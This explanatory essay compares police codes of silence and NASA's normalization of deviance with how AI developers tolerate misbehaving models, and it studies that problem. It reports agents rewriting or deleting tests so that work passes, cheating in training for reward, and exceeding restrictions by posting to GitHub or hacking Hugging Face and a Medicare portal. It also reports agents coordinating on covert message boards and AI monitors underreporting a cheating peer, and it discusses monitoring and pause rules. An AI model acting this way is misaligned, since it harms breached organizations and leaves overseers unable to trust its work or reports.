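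Such training is appealing partly because it need not conflict with loyalty. An officer who grabs his partner's arm before a second punch protects the prisoner and may also save his partner's career. For the same reason, the training could reduce violence without weakening the code of silence. An officer who has stopped the second punch may feel that he has done his duty and need not report the first.

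New Jersey required all its police officers to take the one-day ABLE course. More than 15,000 answered a questionnaire immediately before it and more than 12,000 immediately afterwards, and their attitudes moved significantly in the direction the course teaches. That is encouraging, but officers might give the approved answers simply because they had just spent a day learning them. The study had no untrained comparison group, and researchers could match before-and-after answers for only a limited number of officers. Officers who disliked the course may also have been less likely to fill in the second questionnaire.

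There is less evidence on whether peer-intervention training changes how officers behave. In 2022 the National Policing Institute found no effect on citizens' complaints, use of force or referrals for early support and guidance. The result may be unreliable because the COVID-19 pandemic could have affected all three.

A department can also impose a duty to intervene, which makes standing by an offense in itself. None of the evaluations described here tested such a duty separately from training. If officers judge rules by how they are enforced, as they did in the three agencies, a duty to intervene will mean little in a department that never disciplines anyone for standing by. The duty is also hardest for officers with the least status. Simpson and Kirk note that two of the three officers who looked on while Chauvin knelt on Floyd's neck were rookies.

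More than 400 American agencies have adopted ABLE training, but Georgetown University's *Active Bystandership for Law Enforcement (ABLE) Project* acknowledges that rigorous evidence of its effect on behavior is limited. The university is running a randomized trial that assigns clusters of officers, rather than individuals, to a treatment or control group. This should reduce the risk that trained officers pass on what they have learned to untrained partners and so hide the effect. The trial will compare use of force, complaints and survey answers.

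Even these records could mislead, because trained officers might report each other more often and so appear to misbehave more. Counting complaints from the public separately from complaints by colleagues would help.

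## The argument that AI developers could come to tolerate misbehaving models

AI developers face a related problem. Their models sometimes violate a restriction but still complete the task, and the people who notice have to decide how to respond.

The clearest examples come from coding agents, which are AI programs that write, edit and run software on their own once given a task. Engineers usually check software with automated tests. According to *Introducing Consort* (2026), which presents a system for controlling coding agents, agents sometimes disable or delete these tests so that the software appears to pass.

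The argument is that staff who see AI misbehavior may come to tolerate it in three ways. They may excuse it because the task got done and nothing bad followed. They may stop recording it because it happens often and each record takes time. Or they may keep quiet because they expect trouble if they speak up.

Models do break limits in ways that are easy to miss. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents frequently overstepped while appearing to complete their tasks, and that checking only the finished task did not reveal it. On file-management tasks, agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5 percent of cases. Most such episodes waste effort and reduce trust rather than cause irreversible damage, according to *Introducing Consort*. People get used to misbehavior more easily when it rarely does lasting harm.

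### The Challenger launch

The argument draws on the *normalization of deviance*, the gradual acceptance of an unsafe practice that has not yet led to disaster. The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed the idea in a 1996 book about the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart after liftoff in 1986, killing all seven people aboard.

The cause was the failure of an O-ring, a rubber seal that kept hot gas from escaping between segments of a booster rocket. In the hours before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and it was 36°F at liftoff.

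According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, Vaughan chose the case because it looked like typical misconduct by calculating managers. But she found in the records that NASA had a clear procedure for making decisions and that its staff consistently followed it.

In a chapter of NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), Vaughan explains how following procedure could end in disaster. Gas first eroded an O-ring on the second shuttle flight. The design specifications allowed no erosion, but engineers examined the damage, calculated that the seal could have tolerated more erosion, and let the flights continue. That decision set a precedent for later decisions.

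The later damage was hard to interpret. After a flight with erosion, the next might have little or none, so engineers thought they had fixed the problem. Some damage came from circumstances so unusual that they did not expect it to recur. When damage recurred often, they took it as a sign the machine was working as predicted. Over time, officials moved the problem to a lower risk category.

The shuttle had flown 24 times without a loss before the Challenger disaster, but that record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. If every launch had carried a 1 in 20 chance of disaster, 24 straight successes would still have happened about 29 percent of the time.

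NASA was also short of money and had to keep to its schedule to secure funding from Congress. It still halted flights to fix faults that clearly threatened the shuttle, such as a cracked fuel duct, but not to study an ambiguous fault that the shuttle seemed to withstand. Senior officials relied on the project teams for information, so once a team had accepted the erosion, it told its superiors that the erosion was acceptable. Vaughan calls this *structural secrecy*, because the way NASA was organized kept people who could have acted on the problem from seeing how serious it was.

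The evening before the Challenger launch, 34 people discussed the cold weather in a teleconference. Vaughan writes in the NASA (2006) volume that managers asked the engineers to prove it was unsafe to fly, when normally they had to prove it was safe. The engineers pressed their concerns for a while, then stopped speaking up.

In 2003, foam from the fuel tank struck the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch, and the shuttle broke up on its return, killing another seven people. NASA had seen foam damage since the first shuttle flight in 1981 and treated it as a maintenance problem. Engineers had written worried memos about the O-rings, but Vaughan found none about foam in the years before the accident.

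### Four conditions at AI companies

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI companies now show four conditions that preceded earlier disasters. Johann Rehberger earlier applied Vaughan's idea to AI in an essay that the programmer Simon Willison discusses in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (2025). Willison had already been worried that people might not care about a known security weakness in AI models until it caused serious economic harm.

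Besides Challenger, Barkett and colleagues use the examples of the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019.

| Condition | Earlier disaster | What they see at AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | Challenger's launch had already slipped several times | Competition between companies, and between the United States and China, makes safety work look like an obstacle |
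| False assurance from past success | Each safe shuttle flight made the next approval easier | A model that passes its evaluations and causes no disaster lowers the bar for the next one |
| Structural secrecy | Operators at Three Mile Island handled minor faults informally, without systematic reporting | Warnings from safety teams may not reach the people who decide on a release |
| Eroded oversight | Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee | Companies write, carry out and enforce their own safety policies |

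All four descriptions are plausible, but the evidence for them is uneven. For example, Barkett and colleagues say that the burden of proof at AI companies has shifted to those who urge caution, as it did at NASA. Three of the four works they cite for this date from 2018 or earlier, years before ChatGPT, so those three cannot be evidence of how companies now approve a release.

Their last condition also fits awkwardly, because oversight has to exist before it can erode, and they call the governance of AI embryonic. They reply that without a mature standard, whatever the industry does becomes the standard. That may be true, but it means the industry never had a norm to drift away from. The idea fits a single model better, since an agent that rewrites a test despite instructions not to has broken a definite rule.

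All three cases ended in disaster, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that such cases show how the process works, not how often it leads to failure. Many organizations work under deadlines, trust their past successes and have poor communication between departments, yet never have a catastrophe. Finding these conditions at an AI company therefore does little to show how likely a disaster is.

Barkett and colleagues also concede that "consistency is not proof". Safety researchers have left AI companies, and the companies have revised their safety policies, but both facts would also fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. Barkett and colleagues suggest comparing successive versions of the policies. Revisions should follow new information about safety if a company is learning, and competitors' moves if it is normalizing deviance.

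Nobody appears to have made this comparison yet. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a change in the direction that normalization would predict, but a company might also drop a pledge because a rival released a better model or because the pledge had proved unworkable.

### Normalization and the code of silence

Barkett and colleagues' cases are all engineering disasters, and they do not discuss the police. This matters because normalization and a code of silence are different ways of tolerating a problem. Officers under a code of silence know that a colleague has done wrong and keep it out of the record, whereas NASA's engineers recorded the erosion, discussed it in formal reviews and sincerely concluded that it was acceptable.

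AI misbehavior has something in common with both O-ring erosion on the space shuttle and police misconduct. Engineers build a model and must judge it, as they did the O-ring. But erosion never helped a shuttle reach orbit, whereas an agent that rewrites a test may finish its task only because it broke a rule. This makes the agent more like the officer whose false heroin report puts a dealer in prison. Engineers under a deadline might therefore welcome the result, not merely tolerate how the agent got it.

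The police surveys give some reason to doubt that a useful result is enough to keep officers silent about misconduct. In most countries, officers were more willing to turn in a colleague for the false heroin report than for a kickback that enriched only the colleague.

Both kinds of tolerance could exist in the same company. The team that works with an agent every day might stop minding that it alters tests, while a newcomer who does mind says nothing for fear of looking naive. At NASA, too, some people had relevant information but felt unable to speak up because they lacked the rank or expertise.

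### What would carry over from the police

Officers who expect their colleagues to stay silent are much more likely to say they would stay silent too, although nobody has shown that the expectation causes the silence. The same pattern could appear among staff at AI developers, even if they feel no loyalty to the model. If one engineer records every test his model alters and others record none, he will seem slow and his model will look worse than theirs.

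The finding that officers learn how serious misconduct is from what their department punishes would probably also apply to AI developers. If altered tests never delay a release, a new engineer will conclude that they don't matter much, regardless of the company's safety policy.

Customers may add to the pressure. In *ParanoiaEval* (2026), developers judged the work of coding agents that sometimes took unnecessary precautions, such as excessive testing. They would accept the output as it was in 38 percent of runs with unnecessary precautions and 78 percent of runs without them. The developers had good reason to dislike wasted effort, but a company that trains its agents to please them may remove some useful caution too.

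Police supervisors are more willing than other officers to report misconduct, but this may not carry over to AI companies, where a manager may also be responsible for the launch date. Before both shuttle accidents, the managers who heard the engineers' concerns were responsible for schedule as well as safety, and they made decisions that minimized the risk of delay.

Concern for colleagues is also a large part of why police officers stay silent. A model has no career to lose and cannot shun the engineer who reports it, but a report may hurt the careers of the people who trained it by delaying their release or reflecting badly on their work. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023) reports interviews with staff who promoted ethical practices at technology companies. It found that promotions could depend on meeting launch deadlines and improving metrics, which discouraged people from pursuing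 concerns that might stall a product. One interviewee said it was risky to be loud about slowing things down.

People may also be more tolerant of wrongdoing when a machine does it. *AI assistants encourage dishonesty* (Rahwan, 2025) reports that, across 13 experiments with more than 8,000 participants, people behaved less honestly when they delegated tasks to AI. But these participants were using AI for their own tasks, whereas an engineer whose agent disobeys an instruction has not asked for the misbehavior and may be annoyed by it.

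Companies can log what an agent does, whereas much police work leaves no record. But somebody has to read the logs, and a long list of problems can make each one seem minor. The commission that investigated the Challenger disaster found that this had happened with NASA's list of critical items.

A company could have other AI models check the logs, but those models might not report what they find. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026), AI agents worked in teams with an agent that cheated, and only about 30 percent mentioned the cheating in their final reports. Two Claude models, made by Anthropic, mentioned it in 87 to 97 percent of their reports, while the other models did so in 20 percent or fewer. Staff who rely on such reports may never learn about some misbehavior, so their silence would not show that they tolerate it.

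Rules for models are also newer and less settled than rules for police. Every officer knows that theft is forbidden, but engineers may reasonably disagree about whether an agent should ever change a test, since some tests are wrong. An engineer who does not report such a change may believe the agent was allowed to make it.

AI staff also discuss these dangers openly, whereas most police officers do not talk openly about corruption. Barkett and colleagues grant that the AI safety community is much more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage, but argue that awareness will not prevent normalization while the pressures remain. They admit this is hard to verify. The Philadelphia police survey offers some support, since officers rejected the code of silence more readily in principle than in particular cases. Similarly, an engineer might sign an open letter about AI risk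 but not report an altered test the day before a launch.

### An illustrative scenario

The police integrity questionnaire could help show whether and how staff at AI developers tolerate misbehaving models. The scenario and answers below are invented for illustration.

*A coding agent has the task of repairing a program until all its tests pass. Its instructions forbid it to change the tests. It cannot repair one fault, so it rewrites the test that detects the fault. All the tests now pass, the agent reports that the task is complete, and the team releases the program on time. An engineer notices the changed test the next day.*

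| Question | What the answer could reveal |
|---|---|
| 1. How serious do you consider this behavior to be? | Whether the engineer excuses it |
| 2. How serious do most people on your team consider it? | Whether the engineer feels alone in minding it |
| 3. Would your company regard it as a violation of its rules? | Whether the rule is clear |
| 4. What *should* follow if the company found out? | How strong a response the engineer thinks right |
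| 5. What *would* follow? | What the company has taught its staff to expect |
| 6. Would you report it to the company's safety team? | Whether the engineer would speak up |
| 7. Would most people on your team report it? | Whether the engineer expects others to stay silent |

Questions 4 and 5 need new answer choices because penalties such as suspension without pay can't be applied to an AI agent. The new scale might be 1 (nothing), 2 (a note in the team's records), 3 (clearer instructions), 4 (taking the agent off such work), 5 (retraining the model) and 6 (delaying the model's release). Researchers would first have to check that staff agree on this order.

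An engineer may think the agent should be taken off such work (4) but expect only a note (2). His disciplinary fairness score is then 4 − 2 = +2, which means he considers the response too lenient. The response doesn't need to be fair to the agent, but the agent's team may feel that a delayed release is unfair to them. Staff who see it as unfair might report less, as officers did in some studies when they considered the expected discipline too harsh.

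Suppose two teams both average 4.6 on question 3, so they know the agent broke a rule. The first team rates the act's seriousness at 2.1 and its own willingness to report it at 2.0. It has probably excused the behavior, and it needs to hear why altered tests matter. The second team rates seriousness at 4.5 but willingness to report at only 2.2, which looks more like a code of silence. That team needs a safe way to report altered tests.

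The questionnaire would miss one of the three forms of tolerance because it does not ask whether staff would record the episode. An engineer who does not send the changed test to the safety team might still note it in the team's log, or might not. A separate question about the log would distinguish the two cases.

To learn whether a team had *become* tolerant, the company would have to repeat the survey, perhaps with each new model. Comparing new and long-serving staff would be quicker but less reliable, since the people who minded the misbehavior most may have left.

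An experiment could test whether success makes people more forgiving. Half of the respondents would read that the program was released on time, and the other half that another fault delayed it anyway. The agent does the same thing in both versions, so if the first group rated the act as less serious, the good result would be the reason.

### What surveys of developers and AI staff have asked

No published survey appears to have asked AI staff whether they would report a model that broke its limits. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that works to protect AI employees who raise concerns, has come closest. With Coventry University, it has invited staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta to take an anonymous survey about barriers to speaking up, the channels open to them and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI has promised a report, but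 no results seem to be public yet.

The survey will not allow AI companies to be ranked as the 30 American police agencies were, because respondents do not have to name their employer and AIWI says it does not compare companies. Staff may also doubt the promise of anonymity, because AIWI says both that it collects no metadata and that it detects impostors by monitoring metadata on how people complete the survey.

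AI staff have had some reason to be careful about speaking up. Until 2024, OpenAI required departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements to keep their vested equity, according to The Information, though it has since dropped the requirement. In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a policy that protects employees who raise issues, including about AI safety. The policy may make reporting safer, but it will not help when engineers no longer see a model's misbehavior as something to report.

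*Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) surveyed software practitioners about ethical issues in software they had worked on. Of the 123 who said their software had such issues, 61 percent felt that their opinions on them were valued. About 25 percent of those who answered said they could rarely or never intervene, and 19 percent rarely or never shared their views with more senior colleagues. These answers concern ethical problems in general, not an agent that disobeys instructions.

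*Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, suggests that such developers supervise their agents closely. Developers who do so should be more likely to notice a changed test. They may still correct it themselves without telling anyone, which protects their own program but leaves the company that made the agent uninformed.

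Records of real work show how developers respond when an agent misbehaves. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) analyzed 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that the agent did more than the developer had asked in 10.2 percent of the episodes in which something went wrong. Developers took over the work themselves in 13.3 percent of these cases, a higher rate than for any other kind of failure. In the remaining cases, developers did not necessarily tolerate the overreach, because they could also tell the agent to undo the change.

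Such records could give AI companies a better check on survey answers than police departments have. Researchers could find the times an engineer saw that an agent had changed a test it was forbidden to change, then count how many led to a report. If most engineers said they would report the change but few had done so, the company would know not to rely on the survey. The engineers would need a credible promise that nobody would use the count against them, or they might avoid looking at the tests.

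## How AI developers have responded to misbehaving models so far

Since July 2026, AI companies have disclosed several cases in which their models broke the limits set for them, sometimes by entering other organizations' computer systems. The companies' responses are some evidence of how much AI misbehavior their staff tolerate. The useful questions about each case are who noticed the problem, whether anyone acted on earlier signs, how long disclosure took, and what followed.

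Most of the detail concerns OpenAI and comes from its own reports. These are frank in places, but OpenAI had reason to choose its words carefully. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company in the same week it published its fullest report, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### A pause that no outsider had forced

The first case began when OpenAI let some of its staff use a new model designed to work alone for long periods. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model did things the company's tests had not caught. In one instance, OpenAI told it to post the results of an experiment only to Slack, an internal chat service. The experiment's public instructions told entrants to post on the website GitHub, and the model got around its restrictions to post there.

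OpenAI's monitoring caught the problems, and the company paused access. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can stop the session. OpenAI then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. The company restored limited access, and by July 20 it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks.

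The result that the model published on GitHub improved on a public benchmark, and several later record-setting entries cited it. OpenAI paused the model anyway, so the good result did not lead it to excuse the behavior. This is probably the best evidence against tolerance among the cases here, because OpenAI acted before any public scandal. However, the post gives no dates for the incidents or the pause, so it is unclear how much misbehavior staff saw before they acted.

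OpenAI also did not apply the lesson throughout the company in time. It did not use the new safeguards in its tests of hacking ability because it wanted to see what the models could do without them. It published its account of the pause on July 20, the same day it found evidence that agents in one of those tests had broken into another company's systems.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant its agents to work in isolation from each other and from the internet. Many had impossible tasks and looked for ways to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages on an improvised message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

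Hugging Face was the first to notice the intrusion, and OpenAI (2026) acknowledged in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped it on its own. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a customer to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected.

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble well before then. The table follows the chronology in OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

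| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance did not reach the leaders who later handled the July 5 incident |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raised an alarm, which responders traced to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
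| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | They took the service offline and rebuilt it, and hacking tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | Another alarm, traced to the same kind of test | They began stopping the tests |
| July 20 | Evidence linked the agents to the Hugging Face breach | They informed Hugging Face and began wider containment |

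Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it disclosed it quickly, telling Hugging Face on the day it found the link and the public a day later. Its response to the earlier signs was much weaker, and it concedes that some of them could have led it to act sooner.

Of the decisions OpenAI has described, the one on June 27 comes closest to the normalization that Barkett and colleagues fear. Staff knew that agents were communicating in a way nobody had authorized, and they let the test continue without hiding anything. They had investigated the alarm and concluded that it did not justify stopping, much as NASA's engineers did with the O-ring damage.

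A more innocent explanation is that a responder could easily have thought the agents were doing their assignment. They were taking a hacking test, so staff expected some suspicious activity on the network. OpenAI's account gives no reason for the decision, so it does not show whether staff had grown used to such behavior or had misread it.

Information was also scattered. One team had seen the message board in May and on-call staff had seen it in June, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not realize that it existed or why it mattered. This resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy more than a code of silence. The resemblance would be weaker if the May team had raised the alarm and been ignored, or had decided that reporting was not worth the trouble. The published account does not establish whether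 either happened.

OpenAI's investigation found that its training may have encouraged the behavior. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing it. The agent gained access to the original, copied it and received a reward for a correct answer. Such cheating became more common over the training runs that led to the model behind most of the attack. Because the grading was automatic, the model could learn from the cheating without an engineer approving it. OpenAI adds that it sometimes wants its agents to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide which ones to discourage.

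OpenAI calls the intrusion an outlier caused by a rare combination of events in its technical report, but a "warning shot" in a blog post published the same day. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile. NASA's engineers had also treated some of the O-ring damage as an outlier. More importantly, OpenAI treated the intrusion as a reason to change its procedures, but the word "outlier" makes the weeks of earlier signs easy to overlook.

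### What the outside investigation could examine

Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both independent groups that study AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI and took no payment for the assessment. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it.

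Their scope was a bigger limitation. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked them to look only at events between July 7 and July 13. Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) complained to the company about this restriction, citing a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms.

The investigators learned a good deal about why the agents behaved as they did. But the training incidents in May and OpenAI's own investigation were outside their scope, and the decision on June 27 came before the period they mainly examined. Those are the most important parts for judging whether staff tolerated misbehavior, and the only detailed account of them comes from OpenAI.

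### Cases that took longer to disclose

SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) describes another case, in which outside researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found roughly 17,000 posts on a long-dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI's agents had been using the wiki as a message board. The researchers published their findings on September 4, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode. Nolan's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (2026) reports that the company had kept quiet for weeks. Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026) reports that OpenAI conceded such incidents called for more transparency.

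The Medicare case took longer. On June 18, OpenAI gave an agent an internal test that involved researching medical spending in Australia. The agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and obtained some non-public data. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records.

Neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI discovered it when reviewing old training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. Its security team had recorded the incident by August 12, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on documents tabled in the Australian parliament. OpenAI emailed the agency that runs Medicare on September 10, which was 29 days after that record and 84 days after the breach.

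Some of the later delay was on the Australian side. OpenAI had emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about OpenAI's delay but also said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

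OpenAI has given more than one reason for waiting. It first said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry on October 6 that staff had thought of the breach as "a technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts.

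Both explanations are believable, but the second is more relevant to why organizations tolerate misconduct. Staff who see a break-in as a software fault may handle it competently without asking whether the public should know, even if they neither approve of it nor want to hide it.

Kwon apologized, and OpenAI now says it will notify those affected even before it has all the facts. According to KBC, it told the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This shows that the earlier delay was avoidable, though one case under intense public scrutiny is not enough to establish a lasting change.

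In the Hugging Face and wiki cases, OpenAI spoke publicly within days of someone else's announcement. In the Medicare case, which nobody outside the company seems to have known about, OpenAI took four weeks to tell even the victim. This is consistent with OpenAI disclosing faster when others already know. But there are only three cases, and the Hugging Face attack was by far the most serious, which could by itself explain the speed.

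The Medicare case is also evidence against a strict code of silence. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach might never have become known if OpenAI had not sent the email. A company that wanted to hide its agents' misconduct could probably have kept quiet with little risk.

Other developers have disclosed incidents too. On July 30, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In September, Google confirmed an incident from May. These delays of up to about four months do not by themselves show tolerance, because the companies may have discovered the incidents late. The time between discovery and disclosure would be better evidence, but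 it is known for few cases besides OpenAI's.

### Pauses and promises

On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, and it delayed its largest training runs. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to review old records for misbehavior, according to Information Age. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the review goes back to November 2025. In September, OpenAI shelved the planned release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model after internal safety tests. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks over the summer.

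Together, these measures suggest that OpenAI had not come to see misbehavior as normal, but most of them came after the Hugging Face attack became public, when the company also faced investigations and angry customers. Police departments also introduce reforms after scandals, and we can learn little from those reforms about what the departments tolerated before. The shelved release is stronger evidence than the other measures taken after the attack, because OpenAI acted on its own test results before the model reached the public.

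One of OpenAI's new rules addresses the kind of decision staff made on June 27. When a monitor raises a severe alarm, the safety, security and research teams have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, the reverse of what happened before the Challenger launch. The rule will help only if the monitor detects the behavior and staff don't get into the habit of declaring alarms false.

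Anthropic's record is mixed. In February 2026 it removed a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Such a pledge matters most when competition makes a pause expensive, so removing it leaves the decision to managers when they are under the most pressure. Even so, Anthropic paused some training a few months later. The change is therefore better evidence of what the company is willing to promise than of how its staff respond to a particular incident.

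California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November, alleging at least 80 cyber incidents. He called the Hugging Face attack the predictable result of a company culture that puts growth and rapid development above safety, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory has identified the same challenge. That may be true, but it does not refute Bonta's claim, because competing companies could easily share a culture. No court has yet tested the allegations.

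OpenAI has since given outsiders more access. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire will examine its internal models and systems. They may see training data and monitoring systems and talk to the researchers responsible, depending on what each evaluation needs. The firms could use this access to answer questions about staff decisions that the first investigation left out, although the published plans focus on the models and their safeguards.

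### Whether cheating counts as success

A company can also tolerate misbehavior through the way it measures a model, without anyone deciding to excuse it. In June 2026, METR estimated the *time horizon* of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two OpenAI models later involved in the Hugging Face attack. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing.

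METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those runs counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR does not consider these figures robust, but the gap between them is too large to ignore.

A company that checked only whether the model had finished each task would get the higher figure. It might then believe the model was much more capable than it was, even if nobody involved had seen or approved of the cheating. In the survey adapted for AI staff, an engineer at such a company could sincerely condemn an agent that rewrites a test and still rely every day on scores that count such rewrites as successes.

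### How staff can raise concerns

Employees, not just monitors, can notice a misbehaving model, so it matters how a company handles their reports. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had a policy protecting staff who raise concerns, and that in September it began introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues. Its plans after the Hugging Face attack also include rules on which behavior staff must escalate and who can order a pause.

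If OpenAI carries out these rules, they would solve a problem that protection from retaliation does not. The team that saw the message board in May may have been unafraid to speak up and still not known that it mattered, or whom to tell. The rules would make explicit how serious such behavior is, which even the well-regarded police agencies largely left officers to work out for themselves.

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and applies to the most advanced AI models, protects employees who report dangers if their job is to assess or manage the most serious safety risks. It also requires large developers to give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The dangers covered are catastrophes that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law probably would not protect an engineer who reports that a coding agent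 has altered a test, although normalization would be most likely to begin with such minor cases.

There is some evidence that staff speak up. Five people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI employees had raised concerns about the company's information security with its executives and board, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026). One worry was that too many people could read internal research documents. OpenAI says it keeps its most sensitive projects in separate systems and regularly checks its security.

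These warnings show that some of OpenAI's staff did speak up. But the warnings were about protecting company secrets, and an employee who raises that concern is plainly on the company's side. Staff may be less willing to report that a promising model cheats, because doing so could delay a colleague's project. Warnings also achieve little if nobody acts on them. The employees had reportedly raised these concerns for years, but according to one source, OpenAI did not move about a quarter of the engineers responsible for its production systems to security work until August 2026.

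Evidence of retaliation is scarce and disputed. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher at OpenAI, warned its board in 2023 that the Chinese authorities might gain access to the company's technology. He later said the warning contributed to his dismissal, but OpenAI denied that it did. In none of the incidents described here has anyone publicly claimed that an employee suffered for reporting a misbehaving model. That could mean companies treat such employees well, or that few employees have reported anything their managers did not want to hear.

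### What disclosed cases cannot show

Disclosed cases cannot show how much misbehavior went unreported. Before the public hears of a case, somebody has to notice the behavior, recognize that it matters, report it to people with authority, and decide to disclose it. A case can be lost at any of these steps, and OpenAI's incidents were nearly lost at several. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach for almost two months. The message board was noticed twice before the people in charge understood it. OpenAI did not disclose the wiki posts until outsiders found them.

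The number of known cases depends heavily on who is counting. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September, came with six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior from the previous six months. ("Misalignment" is the industry's term for model behavior that its developers did not intend.) California alleges at least 80 incidents. METR has documented 44 across several major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organizations. These figures measure different things, so they do not necessarily contradict each other, and none of them is a rate of misbehavior.

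A longer list of incidents may only reflect a more thorough search, as with official records of police corruption. OpenAI found the Medicare breach because it reviewed its old records. Anthropic says it reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts for similar breaches of Australian government websites and found none. That result is reassuring only to the extent that the search could have detected such a breach.

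Selection bias can also make staff look more tolerant than they are. The public knows about the alarm of June 27 because a disaster followed, but not how many other alarms the same staff rightly dismissed after investigating that month, or how many tests they stopped in time. The decision looks like an ordinary mistake if they cleared 200 harmless alarms and misjudged one, but much more like normalization if they cleared every alarm regardless of what it showed.

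Companies could provide better evidence by publishing how many alarms they receive, how many lead to a pause, and how long each decision takes. Outside evaluators could also estimate how many cases staff miss. Suppose staff logged 60 cases of misbehavior from one month of testing. Evaluators who have not seen the log search the same month's transcripts and find 40 cases, 30 of which are in the log. Staff therefore caught three-quarters of the cases the evaluators found. If they also caught three-quarters of all cases, there were about 80 in total, and about 20 went unlogged.

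The estimate would be too low if both searches missed the same subtle cases, which is likely when they use similar monitoring tools. It would still be more informative than a count of disclosures. Apollo Research, one of the new evaluators, is due to receive records of the behavior that OpenAI has flagged and how OpenAI intervened, so it may soon be able to try such an estimate.
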